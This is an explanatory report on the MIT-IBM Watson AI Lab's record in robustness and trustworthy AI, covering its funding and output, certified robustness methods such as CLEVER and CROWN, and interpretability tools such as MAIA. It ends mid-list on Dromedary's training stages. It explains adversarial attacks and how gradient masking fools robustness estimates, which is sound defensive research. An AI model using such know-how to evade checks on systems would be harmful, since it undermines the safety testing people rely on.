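# The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's record in robustness and trustworthy AI, 2017 to 2026

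## What was the lab, how much did it produce, and where did its people go?

The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab was a joint research programme of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and IBM. It began in September 2017 and ran until April 2026, when the partners added quantum computing to its remit and renamed it the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab. It mainly funded projects that MIT professors and IBM researchers ran together, on subjects from weather forecasting and chip design to language models. Some of these projects were on what IBM and the lab call trustworthy AI, which covers robustness, interpretability, fairness, privacy and reliability.

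Robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct answers when its inputs change. These changed inputs include adversarial examples, which someone has altered slightly to make the model fail. Certification means proving that no change smaller than a stated size can alter a given model's answer on a given input. Interpretability is the study of what a model's internal parts represent and do. Alignment means getting a model to act as its developers and users intend, though some of the lab's papers use the word only for following instructions.

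### Money, projects and leadership

IBM pledged $240 million over ten years to support scientists at both IBM and MIT, according to the founding announcement in I-Connect007's *IBM and MIT to Pursue Joint Research in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). The plan had four areas: algorithms, the physics and hardware of AI, applications in industries such as health care and cybersecurity, and the effect of AI on prosperity. Robustness was not one of them, so research on trustworthy AI had to be justified project by project. The announcement mentioned robustness only as a quality that future learning systems should have, and it listed the privacy of medical data as one possible application.

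In its report to the president for 2020–21, MIT counted more than 330 proposals and 125 grants in the lab's first four years, spread over 24 departments, labs and centres. Experts from both institutions reviewed each proposal, a joint steering committee discussed it, and the lab's chairs made the final decision. David Cox, the lab's director on the IBM side, said in Xconomy's *New Deals May Double $240M Funding For MIT-IBM AI Lab, Director Says* that each partner supplied at least one person per project. In a typical team, described in the lab's *2023-2024 Annual Report*, Luca Daniel of MIT worked with Subhro Das and Lam Nguyen of IBM on neural networks that follow physical laws, such as the conservation of energy, when they predict how a system will change.

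Cox attributed the collaboration's success mostly to proximity. In a 2026 IBM Research interview, *IBM charts a new research path with MIT*, he argued that money alone would have failed, and that IBM needed its own capable researchers near the campus, working beside the students. The ten-year commitment also helped because it gave people time to get to know each other.

Other companies could also pay to join. The first four were Samsung, the medical device maker Boston Scientific, the construction technology firm Nexplore and the financial data provider Refinitiv. Cox told Xconomy that member companies might eventually double the original investment. By mid-2021, seven members had brought in $30 million, an eighth of IBM's pledge. In return, each member got between one and five active research projects, along with tools that IBM's engineers adapted to its business. By October 2025, most of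 the lab's current projects were aimed at features or products for IBM, for members or for other real-world uses, according to MIT's *Creating AI that matters* (2025).

The $240 million averages $24 million a year, but the MIT side spent well below that in the years for which MIT gave figures. It spent $6.4 million in fiscal year 2020, according to MIT's report for 2019–20, and $9.4 million the year after. The rest presumably paid for IBM's own researchers, computing and premises, since the pledge covered both sides. Neither report gives separate figures for robustness or interpretability, so they don't show what the lab's trustworthy AI research cost.

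Cox shared the directorship with Aude Oliva, a senior research scientist at MIT who works on computer vision. Each institution also had a chair above the directors, initially Dario Gil for IBM and Anantha Chandrakasan for MIT. In the early years, Cox had high hopes for neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. He expected it to need less data and make decisions more transparently. The arrival of ChatGPT changed what the lab worked on. The lab's *2022-2023 Annual Report* describes a shift towards generative AI and foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks), and some of the resulting research went into Granite, IBM's family of open language models.

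Cox and Oliva stayed in charge when the lab changed its name in 2026. The renamed lab has three focus areas (AI, algorithms and quantum computing), each with one lead from MIT and one from IBM, according to MIT Schwarzman College of Computing and IBM's *The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab launches to shape the future of AI*. Trustworthy AI is not a separate area there either. The announcement mentions reliability, transparency and trust as needs of the business systems that the AI group will study.

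### What the totals count

The lab's successor, the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab, keeps an archive page titled *MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab*. For 2017 to 2026, it lists over 210 projects, over 150 MIT faculty members, over 200 IBM researchers, over 1,500 peer-reviewed articles and 61 patent disclosures. The lab also funded more than 500 students and postdoctoral researchers. Another of the successor's pages, *Inside the lab*, gives the number of articles as over 1,600. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, since both are rounded minimums, the second page is undated, and papers from a finished project can keep coming out for a year or two.

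The citation figures date from three different times. The usual measure is the h-index, the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each.

| Date | Source | Peer-reviewed papers | h-index | Citations | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | MIT | 130, joint papers only | | | 30 submitted |
| 2023–24 | MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab | | 137 | over 90,000 | |
| October 2025 | MIT | | 162 | over 128,000 | 54 disclosures |
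| 2026 | MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab | over 1,500 | | | 61 disclosures |
| 2026, undated page | MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab | over 1,600 | 199 | | |

The lab grew, but a wider way of counting probably explains much of the jump in papers. MIT's figure of 130 covers only papers that MIT and IBM researchers wrote together, 30 of them in the latest year. At that pace the lab would have reached about 280 joint papers by 2026, less than a fifth of the 1,500 it now reports. The lab's reporting form for project teams, *MIT IBM Watson AI Lab Project Report* (2026), has separate lists for joint papers, papers by MIT authors alone and papers by IBM authors alone. If the lab adds up all three, many of the 1,500 are not joint papers.

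The same form lists technology disclosures, patent applications and issued patents separately. A disclosure is an inventor's report to the university's licensing office and may not lead to a patent, so 61 disclosures could mean far fewer patents. The figure of 500 students and postdocs is similarly broad. The lab had already funded 91 undergraduates by mid-2021, and an undergraduate placement could be as short as a summer.

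An h-index of 199 is high, and means that 199 of the lab's papers, about one in eight, have at least 199 citations each. But a paper with 5,000 citations adds no more to the index than a paper with 199, and the index cannot fall unless someone removes papers from the list. It would have kept rising for years even if the lab had closed in 2024. Total citations also build up over time. They rose by roughly 40 percent between the 2023–24 report and October 2025, and older papers must account for a good part of that. The counting method may also have changed, because none of the three sources names the citation index it used or lists the papers it counted.

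### How much of it was about trustworthy AI

These totals cover every subject the lab funded, and most had little to do with safety. The 2023–24 report showcases eleven projects. Three are mainly about reliability: Daniel's work on physical systems, a project on measuring a foundation model's uncertainty, and one on teaching people when to rely on an AI assistant. A fourth, on planning agents, mentions safety and interpretability among its benefits. The others deal with biodiversity, image recognition, auction prices, drug discovery, the selection of training data, and models that combine language with sight or sound. A year earlier, two of eleven showcased projects had "trustworthy" or "aligned" in their titles, while others covered weather forecasts, mechanical design and circuits. Showcases are publicity, and the editors may have chosen projects for variety, so the proportions are only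 a rough guide to the portfolio. Still, they make it unlikely that trustworthy AI accounts for most of the 1,500 papers.

Robustness and trustworthy AI were still a recognised theme at the lab. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *2021-2022 Annual Report* includes both "Trusted AI" and "Robustness" on its map of research topics, and its introduction lists models that withstand adversarial attacks among the lab's aims. The lab's successor, the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab, sorts its staff by field on its *Who we are* page, which lists one person under AI safety and one under explainability, compared with seven under computer vision and eleven under quantum computing. These counts understate the effort because the labels are crude. For example, Pin-Yu Chen, an IBM scientist who works on robustness, is on the page but not under AI safety.

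Which papers brought in the citations is harder to establish. The obvious candidates are papers on efficiency, meaning ways to run large models with less memory and computing power. Three of them stand out in the 2023–24 report:

- SmoothQuant evens out extreme values inside a language model, so that the model can store its numbers with fewer bits and lose little accuracy.
- AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) compresses a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to four bits each.
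- StreamingLLM lets a chatbot keep only the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) and the most recent ones in working memory, so that a long conversation needs no more memory than a short one.

In one case, according to the report, this line of work cut a model's memory use to a quarter and tripled its speed while preserving its performance. Other developers have a clear reason to want this, since anyone who runs a language model pays for memory. The lab's own publicity also emphasizes compression. It was the first research described in any detail in MIT's October 2025 review of the lab's eight years of achievements, which covers no project on adversarial robustness or interpretability.

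Prominence in a brochure doesn't show how often work is cited, and the published totals don't give citations for individual papers. An h-index of 162 means only that 162 papers have at least 162 citations each, or at least 26,244 together. The other 100,000 or so citations in the October 2025 total could belong to a dozen papers on compression or to hundreds of papers on many topics. Efficiency work may well be cited more than safety work, but showing that would require counts for individual papers, taken from one index on one date.

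### Which work belongs to the lab

This report credits a paper to the lab if it names the lab as an author's affiliation or as a funder. A rule is needed because IBM Research has thousands of papers of its own, MIT has many more, and the same people often worked both inside and outside the lab. Funding is weaker evidence of the lab's role than affiliation. The papers on CLEVER and CROWN, two well-known methods from 2018 for measuring how far an input must change before a neural network gives a different answer, list MIT and IBM Research as affiliations and mention the lab only as a part-funder of two MIT authors. Both papers count, but the lab shares the credit with MIT, IBM and the authors' other funders.

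The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, for attacking and defending models, and AI Fairness 360, for finding and reducing bias, are IBM Research software toolkits. This report excludes them from the lab's record unless a source credits the lab with a particular part.

A researcher's title doesn't show whether a given piece of work came from the lab. The 2023–24 report uses "Lab researchers" for Daniel, an MIT professor, and for Chen and Sijia Liu, who came from the IBM side, but all three could publish work unrelated to the lab. Some projects were only partly the lab's. The report describes SynBench, a test that uses synthetic images to measure how well a vision model trades accuracy against robustness, as a project spanning the lab and IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center.

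### Where its people went

Irene Ko is the clearest example of a researcher the lab trained in trustworthy AI. The lab funded Ko's doctorate at MIT from the first day, with Daniel as supervisor and Chen as the IBM collaborator. Ko worked first on certifying neural networks that process sequences, then on randomized smoothing, which makes a model more robust by averaging its answers over noisy copies of an input. Ko found that randomized smoothing can treat some classes of image much less fairly than others. Ko finished in 2024 and joined IBM. *From MIT to IBM, expediting AI and quantum deployment* (Hinkel, 2026) profiles Ko and two others. Zhang-Wei Hong, who began a doctorate at MIT in 2020, worked on agents that seek out new situations, an idea that also helps to generate test cases for language models. Hong is now on IBM's research staff with the successor lab. Srinivasan Arunachalam,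 a former postdoc, works on quantum machine learning at IBM.

Some people also moved from the lab to MIT. Seungwook Han started as an IBM engineer attached to the lab and then became a doctoral student at MIT. Yoon Kim held an MIT-IBM postdoctoral position before joining the MIT faculty, where Kim's group studies how to make language models more capable and cheaper to run.

These profiles don't show that most of the lab's alumni end up at IBM or MIT. They cover a handful of the 500 or more students and postdocs, and the lab chose whom to feature. Hinkel writes for the successor lab, and the article is about people who moved from MIT to IBM, so it would not include alumni who went elsewhere.

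Staff scientists differ because they already had jobs at IBM. Chen was a principal research scientist there in 2026 and still on the roster. This suggests continuity in the robustness work, but it is little evidence of how much the lab helped Chen's career.

The lab's leaders were senior before they joined it. Cox had been a professor at Harvard. By the time of the 2021–22 report he was IBM's director of exploratory AI research, and by 2026 he was vice president for AI foundations. Gil was a vice president at IBM Research in 2017 and senior vice president and director of research by 2022. Chandrakasan was MIT's dean of engineering when the lab opened and is now its provost. The lab may have helped all three careers, but people in such posts tend to be promoted anyway, and each had much larger responsibilities than the lab.

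It is similarly unclear how much the lab helped its students' careers. MIT admits few doctoral candidates and IBM hires few of those who apply, so most of the people the lab funded would probably have had good careers without it. A fair test would compare them with MIT students from the same years and fields who had other funding, but the profiles don't include that comparison.

The best evidence that the lab made a difference comes from young professors who can say what they would have lacked without it. In MIT MechE's *MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab seed to signal*, an article from March 2026, Jacob Andreas recalls that a lab project on languages with little training data made it possible to start a research group and recruit students. The project came just as language research was shifting to large models, which needed far more computing power, and the lab could provide it. Andreas's group went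 on to multi-year projects that included work on calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The article is promotional, and Andreas is not a neutral source, having received funding from the lab. But the help Andreas describes is specific, and computing on that scale was hard for a new professor to find elsewhere. In April 2026 Andreas became the MIT co-lead for AI at the successor lab.

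## How well did its work on certifying robustness hold up?

Of the two 2018 methods that the lab part-funded, CROWN has held up better than CLEVER. CLEVER estimates how much an input must change before the network's answer changes, but its estimates are sometimes too high, so they cannot serve as guarantees. CROWN proves that changes below a certain size will not alter the answer. Researchers still build on it, and a descendant won the field's main competition in 2026. Such proofs still cover only small changes to an input, and they work best on small networks.

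### Why a guarantee needs a lower bound

The minimum adversarial distortion is the size of the smallest change to a given input that alters the model's answer. Researchers often measure this size with the L2 norm, the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs, or the L-infinity norm, which for an image is the largest change to any single pixel value.

An attack is an algorithm that searches for adversarial examples. If it finds one at a distance of 0.6, that distance is an upper bound on the minimum adversarial distortion, but a better attack might find one at 0.1. A defender needs a certified lower bound, a distance proved safe against any attack, including those not yet invented.

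Finding the exact minimum is feasible only for very small networks. Many networks are built from ReLUs (rectified linear units), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For these networks the problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. The exact verifier Reluplex could take several hours on one input to a network with 300 neurons, according to *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced CROWN. Researchers therefore look for a lower bound that is quick to compute and not too far below the true minimum.

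### How CLEVER estimates the bound

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) starts from the margin, g(x), which is the model's score for the class it originally chose minus its score for a rival class. The original class outscores the rival as long as g(x) is positive.

The local Lipschitz constant, L, is the fastest rate at which g can change within a given region, here a ball around the original input x0. A change δ can therefore lower the margin by at most L times the size of δ:

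g(x0 + δ) ≥ g(x0) − L‖δ‖

The right-hand side stays at or above zero as long as ‖δ‖ is no larger than g(x0)/L, so g(x0)/L is the lower bound. For example, if the margin is 3 and can fall by at most 6 per unit of distance, no change smaller than 0.5 can make the rival class win. The argument holds only inside the ball, so the score cannot exceed the ball's radius. CLEVER takes the smallest score across all rival classes.

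This reasoning is sound if L is known. L is the largest norm of g's gradient anywhere in the ball, and nobody can check every point for the ImageNet images in these tests, which have 150,528 dimensions. The researchers instead drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points and kept the largest gradient norm from each batch. The limiting distribution of such maxima, if there is one, belongs to one of three families, according to a theorem of extreme value theory (the statistics of maxima). The researchers chose the reverse Weibull family because it has a finite upper end-point, fitted it to the 500 maxima, and used the end-point as their estimate of L.

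The method was practical for large networks. On Inception-v3, an image classifier, one batch took 8.9 seconds on a single graphics processor, so 500 batches would take about 74 minutes for each image and rival class. In the paper's tests, 50 or 100 batches were usually enough.

A statistical test found no conflict between the fitted distribution and the sampled maxima for nearly all images, but a good fit does not show that the samples came near the steepest part of the ball. Comparing the CLEVER score with a real attack is a more direct test. If the attack succeeds with a change smaller than the score, the score is not a lower bound for that image. On Inception-v3, the L2 score exceeded the distortion found by the Carlini-Wagner attack for 25 percent of images when the attack aimed for the least likely class, 23 percent for a random class and 15 percent for the runner-up. The figure was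 at most 4 percent on two other large networks, and the L-infinity score never exceeded the attack's distortion on any of the three. The CLEVER paper described the overshoots on Inception-v3 as fairly small, but even small overshoots mean that the score is not a guaranteed lower bound. The score could also be too high for the remaining images, since a stronger attack might succeed with a smaller change.

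The same paper contains larger overshoots on a small network that classifies handwritten digits and was defended by capping the output of each ReLU. With the least likely class as the target, the average L2 score was 3.31, but the attack succeeded with an average change of 2.35. A capped ReLU has a gradient of zero above its cap, so sampling may have underestimated how fast the margin could fall.

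### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

Ian Goodfellow, then at Google Brain, made the general case against CLEVER in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018), writing that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He focused on gradient masking, in which a model's gradients give no useful sign of how easily it can be fooled.

His example takes an ordinary, vulnerable network and rounds each input value to one of 255 steps before the network processes it. The rounding hardly affects the network's answers, so an attacker can still fool it. But a rounding function is flat everywhere except at its jumps, and the random points CLEVER samples almost never land on a jump. Every sampled gradient is zero, so CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust.

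Goodfellow replaced the staircase's jumps with steep ramps, because a true staircase has no Lipschitz constant and CLEVER was arguably never meant for such functions. The ramps give the function a Lipschitz constant, and narrowing them makes the chance of sampling a point on one as small as desired. He added that computers round all numbers, which can turn a very small gradient into zero, and that CLEVER doesn't warn its user when this happens.

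Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) answered with two extensions in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, which the lab also part-funded. The first is a second-order score that uses the margin's curvature as well as its slope. If γ is the margin at x0, b the size of the gradient there and a the largest curvature in the ball around x0, the safe distance is (−b + √(b² + 2aγ))/a. On a seven-layer network, this score was higher than the original for 82 percent of images when the target was the runner-up class, but for only 24 percent when the target was random. It has the same weakness as the original, because a is also a maximum that they estimated by sampling. It also requires a twice-differentiable function, which rules out ReLU networks.

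The second extension calculates gradients as if rounding had left the input unchanged, though the network still processes the rounded input. With these substitute gradients, masking no longer inflated the score. On a 121-layer image classifier with random target classes, the average score was 0.356 for the plain network, 0.262 when the images had fewer colour levels and 0.278 when they were compressed.

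CLEVER's developers replied to the objection about numerical precision by saying that they compute gradients from the network's raw class scores, before the final step that tends to flatten out. They also stressed that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know how their network processes its input.

The reply works for masking that the user knows about and can bypass. It doesn't help when masking arises inside the network by accident and nobody notices, which was the failure that worried Goodfellow. The score is also still an estimate. The CROWN paper, whose five authors had all worked on CLEVER, states that CLEVER "is not a certified lower bound". Goodfellow was right on the main point. CLEVER can still be useful for comparing networks or as a hint that an attack is weak, but it doesn't guarantee security.

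### How Fast-Lin and CROWN prove a bound

Fast-Lin and CROWN use linear relaxation instead of sampling. This method encloses a non-linear function between two straight lines to bound its range with little computation. An overlapping group led by Tsui-Wei Weng of MIT developed Fast-Lin first, and it handles only ReLU networks. Zhang and colleagues showed that Fast-Lin is a special case of CROWN, which also covers other common activation functions (the non-linear step that each neuron applies to its input).

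For a ReLU network and a chosen distance ε, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Find the lowest value l and the highest value u that each first-layer neuron's input can take when the network's input moves by at most ε.
2. Enclose each ReLU between two lines over that range. If l and u have the same sign, the ReLU is already a straight line and there is no error. If the range includes both signs, the upper line joins the ReLU's values at l and u, and the lower line passes through zero with a slope between 0 and 1.
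3. Use these lines to bound the inputs of the next layer, and continue layer by layer. For each new bound, replace every ReLU with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the weight that follows it, and work back until only a linear function of the original input remains. A simple formula gives its minimum and maximum within ε.
4. At the last layer, check that the margin stays positive. If it does, try a larger ε, and otherwise a smaller one. The largest ε that passes is the certified lower bound.

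The two methods differ in the lower line of step 2. Fast-Lin gives it the same slope as the upper line, u/(u − l). CROWN gives it a slope of 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU.

A small example shows why this matters. Suppose the margin is g(x) = 1.2 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x), and x can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. For negative x both ReLUs are zero and g is 1.2. For positive x, g equals 1.2 − x, so the true minimum is 0.2, at x = 1. The margin is always positive and the model's answer is safe. To prove this, a method needs a lower bound on ReLU(x) and an upper bound on ReLU(2x):

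| Method | ReLU(x) is at least | ReLU(2x) is at most | g(x) is at least | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0 | 2 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Fast-Lin | 0.5x | x + 1 | 0.2 − 0.5x | −0.3 |
| CROWN | x | x + 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Interval arithmetic tracks only the range of each term, so it allows the first ReLU to be 0 while the second is 2, although no single x produces both. The straight lines used by Fast-Lin and CROWN keep track of x. Part of the error cancels with Fast-Lin and all of it cancels with CROWN, so only CROWN proves that the answer is safe.

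The negative results for the other two methods don't mean that an adversarial example exists. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes verifiers that scale to large networks as usually sound but incomplete. Their proofs are correct, but they can fail to find a proof even when no adversarial example exists.

The example also favors CROWN. Because the range from −1 to 1 is symmetric, every permitted slope leaves the same area between the bounds, and CROWN's rule happens to choose 1. A slope of 0 would have given a bound of −0.8, no better than interval arithmetic. The best slope depends on the rest of the network, so a rule applied to one neuron at a time can miss it.

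In the CROWN paper's tests on larger networks, CROWN improved on Fast-Lin by 19 to 21 percent for a four-layer network that reads handwritten digits, and by 26 percent for a seven-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. CROWN took roughly twice as long as Fast-Lin, but still ran in seconds per image. For a network with over 10,000 neurons, it needed about a minute on one processor core.

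The certified distances were tiny, however. On the seven-layer network, the average in the L-infinity norm rose from 0.00134 to 0.00169. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, even the higher figure is less than half the step between neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file, so the file could not store a change that small. Nobody could compute the true minimum for a network of that size, so it is unclear how far the small distances were due to loose bounds and how far to a fragile network.

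### From CROWN to the 2026 competition

Later work made CROWN easier to apply and its bounds tighter. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) introduced auto_LiRPA, software that automatically derives linear bounds for general network designs. It can also handle some changes to text, such as replacing words with synonyms in a passage given to a sentiment classifier.

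Alpha-CROWN replaced the fixed rule for slopes with a search for the slopes that give the best final bound. Verifiers can tighten the bounds further with branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases, for example by whether a neuron's input is positive or negative. In each case the neuron's ReLU is exactly a straight line, so the bounds improve. Beta-CROWN introduced an efficient way to include the conditions that define each case when calculating the bounds. GCP-CROWN and BICCOS add constraints that exclude impossible combinations of neuron values. The verifier alpha,beta-CROWN combines all of these methods.

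The lab's funding for CLEVER and CROWN went to Weng and Luca Daniel. Neither co-wrote the papers on auto_LiRPA, alpha-CROWN, beta-CROWN, GCP-CROWN or BICCOS, but Huan Zhang, who worked on CROWN as an intern at IBM Research, co-wrote all five. On this evidence, the later methods derive from the lab's work but are not part of its record.

The success of CROWN's successors is still a good test of whether its approach was right. In VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, each problem consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs and a property to prove or refute. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that alpha,beta-CROWN won both tracks. In the main track it solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving the property in 1,982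 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Neither MIT nor IBM is among the organisations listed for the tool.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems. Researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and it adjusts slopes as alpha-CROWN does. A deliberately simple entry shows how much the later steps added. It ran a standard attack, then CROWN and alpha-CROWN without splitting into cases, on a machine with no graphics processor. It produced 544 proofs, about a quarter as many as the winner.

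The winning team may have benefited from familiarity with the problems, since it proposed seven of the main track's 24 sets. But it also achieved the maximum score in the second track. The organisers marked one of its answers as incorrect, in a set that the team had designed to expose faulty verifiers. Errors in the software that computes a certificate can make it wrong even when the mathematics is sound.

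### How far certification scales

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Alpha,beta-CROWN solved all 18 problems on it, some of which allowed changes to a single pixel and others to all 150,528 input values. The organisers' description doesn't state how large these changes were, which affects the difficulty more than the parameter count does. If a change is small enough, most neurons' inputs keep the same sign and the linear bounds are nearly exact.

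Transformers, the design behind today's language models, are harder to verify. The competition included two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, which the winning team had made shallow and narrow so that verifiers could handle them. For changes of 1/255 per pixel value, alpha,beta-CROWN proved 123 of 200 cases. ACT, a tool that finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200. Those proofs are hard to trust, because ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere and the problem set left out most images with known adversarial examples, which would have exposed false proofs.

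Developers can also train a network to be easier to certify, at some cost in accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give results for recent networks of this kind, with certified accuracy meaning the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying correctly:

| Test images | Allowed change per pixel value | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
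| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% |

A change of 2/255 is more than four times the average distance that CROWN certified on its seven-layer network in 2018. Much of that progress comes from training networks for certification, since the networks in the 2018 tests were not trained this way. Computing time also limits what can be certified. With up to 1,000 seconds per image, alpha,beta-CROWN left about 5 percent of 60,000 cases undecided.

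Language models add a different problem because words can't be changed gradually, as a pixel's brightness can. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible sequences of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that a verifier that can only query the model would, in the worst case, have to check every sequence. Proofs are more realistic for sets of inputs with a simple structure, such as the synonym swaps that auto_LiRPA handles. The same paper argues that limiting a model's Lipschitz constant doesn't suit text well, partly because such limits apply to the numbers that represent words, not the words themselves.

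Some researchers certify parts of a language model instead. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for individual attention layers of GPT-2 (124 million parameters), but doesn't certify the text the model produces. In these tests, CROWN performed better than interval arithmetic on small models but worse on GPT-2.

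## What did it add to interpretability, alignment and reliability?

The lab's work in these three areas produced useful tools, but none offers proofs as CROWN does. MAIA, an agent that runs experiments on vision models, has the best evidence of later use, since researchers extended it in 2025 and still used it in October 2026. Dromedary and SALMON showed in 2023 that a short list of written principles could replace most of the new human labels needed to train a chatbot. The LAB paper also describes its method as alignment, but the method mostly teaches skills. Two later methods, one for reducing toxic output and one for spotting overconfident answers, beat earlier ones in many tests, mainly on small models.

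### Which parts of an image generator draw which objects?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce realistic images by training against a second network, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) looked for the parts of a GAN that produce particular objects. Three of the seven authors listed the lab as an affiliation, and the lab helped fund the work.

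The method starts by matching units to objects. Each unit in a layer produces a coarse map of where it is active in the image. The researchers enlarged this map to the size of the image, kept the areas above a threshold, and compared them with the areas that a separate model had labelled as an object such as a table. The score is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover. One unit in a generator of dining-room images scored 0.34 for tables of many colours, shapes and angles. That is a loose match, since two regions of equal size that each cover half of the other would score 0.33.

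A unit can match an object without causing it to appear, so the researchers tested for causation. They regenerated each image twice, once with a group of units set to zero and once with the same units set to a fixed value typical of the object. The group's causal effect is the average difference in how much of the object appears between the two versions. Objects usually depend on several units, so the researchers used an optimisation procedure to find the groups with the largest effect.

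Switching off 20 of a layer's 512 units removed most of the people from generated conference rooms. Switching off other sets of 20 removed most of the curtains and windows, but only shrank the tables and chairs. Switching on the "door" units added a door to a building, in a matching style, but had no effect in the sky or on a tree. Bau and colleagues could not explain how the later layers suppressed the door.

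They also used the method to repair a model. A person needed about ten minutes to pick out 20 units that caused visible flaws. Switching these off improved a standard measure of realism from 43.16 to 27.14 (lower is better), while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human raters preferred the repaired image 72.4 percent of the time. But the realism test used images chosen because they strongly activated the faulty units, so the gain on typical images was probably smaller.

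Many units had no clear meaning. People described each of the 512 units in one layer of a model that generates images of living rooms, and at least half of the descriptions agreed for only 201 units. The automatic method gave confident labels to 154 of those 201, and it can only name concepts in its labelling model's vocabulary.

The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) still explains both stages of GAN Dissection. But diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise, have since replaced GANs for most image generation, so the findings about GAN units now matter less than the practice of testing a unit's effect by switching it on and off.

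### An agent that runs its own experiments

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to automate such investigations, which are slow and expensive when people do them. All seven authors were at MIT. The work's funders included the lab, Open Philanthropy, Hyundai and the National Science Foundation.

MAIA consists of GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that processes images and text, and a set of software tools. To describe a neuron in a vision model, it typically works as follows:

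1. It retrieves the 15 images from a large collection that activate the neuron most.
2. It forms a hypothesis, for example that the neuron responds to bow ties.
3. It writes a short program to test the hypothesis, perhaps by generating a bow tie on a pet and another on a child, or by replacing a bow tie with a plain shirt.
4. It measures how strongly the neuron responds, revises the hypothesis and repeats the process until it can give a description.

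The researchers tested MAIA on 100 neurons from each of three vision models. For each description, GPT-4 chose prompts for images that should activate the neuron and for images that should not, and an image generator produced the images. MAIA's descriptions predicted the neurons' responses better than descriptions from MILAN, an earlier method that describes a fixed set of images without running experiments. MAIA's descriptions were often about as good as those by human experts.

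The team also built 85 artificial neurons for which it knew the correct descriptions. Human judges preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73 percent of comparisons and to a human expert's in 53 percent, though the experts had described only a quarter of the neurons.

In a more practical test, an image classifier had learned to recognise dog breeds partly from their backgrounds, and its accuracy fell to 73.1 percent when the backgrounds changed. Selecting 50 informative neurons with a statistical method raised accuracy to 77.9 percent. MAIA then ran experiments on all 50 and kept the 22 that seemed to respond to the dogs themselves, which raised accuracy to 83.7 percent. Selecting 22 neurons statistically raised it to 86.5 percent, but this required training images with balanced backgrounds. MAIA is therefore most useful when such images are unavailable.

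Rott Shaham and colleagues reported that MAIA is prone to confirmation bias and draws conclusions from too few images, so a person has to supervise it. To reduce the bias, it can have a second copy of GPT-4V describe the images without being given the hypothesis. When the image tools make a mistake, such as removing the wrong object, the experiment doesn't test what it should. Results improved with a better image generator, which suggests that the tools were limiting its performance. The researchers also warned that a model may still have a problem even if MAIA finds none.

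An earlier benchmark that Rott Shaham co-led suggests how hard the task was. Interpretability agents failed to describe almost half of its test functions accurately, according to *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, from MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, CSAIL.

MAIA has remained in use. SAIA, the agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), looks for visual cues that a model relies on. It builds on MAIA's interface, can reuse results from earlier experiments more freely, and can run on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA agent to label visual concepts in up to 25 rounds of experiments, and includes shorter instructions for models that run on a researcher's own computers. In 2024, freely available models were much worse than GPT-4V at this work.

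Other approaches now compete with MAIA. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) changes a feature inside a model that handles both images and text, then has the same model describe the result. The explanations improved with larger language models. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses similar agents to study language models, though it is unclear whether MAIA influenced its design.

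### Replacing human labels with written principles

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which response people will prefer, and the chatbot learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. This takes a lot of labour. Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat, for example, used about 1.4 million human comparisons.

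Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, wanted to avoid most of this labour. Four of the eight authors listed the lab as an affiliation. Their chatbot, Dromedary, started from Meta's LLaMA-65B, a base model that predicts text but has had no training as an assistant. The training had four stages:

1. The base model wrote new user requests, starting from 175 examples and 20 prompts about difficult kinds of question, such as those that require knowledge of the future.
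2. The researchers gave it 16 principles and five worked examples. For each request, it first wrote down which principles applied and then answered.
3. They trained the model on these answers with the principles and examples removed, so that it would answer in the same way without them.
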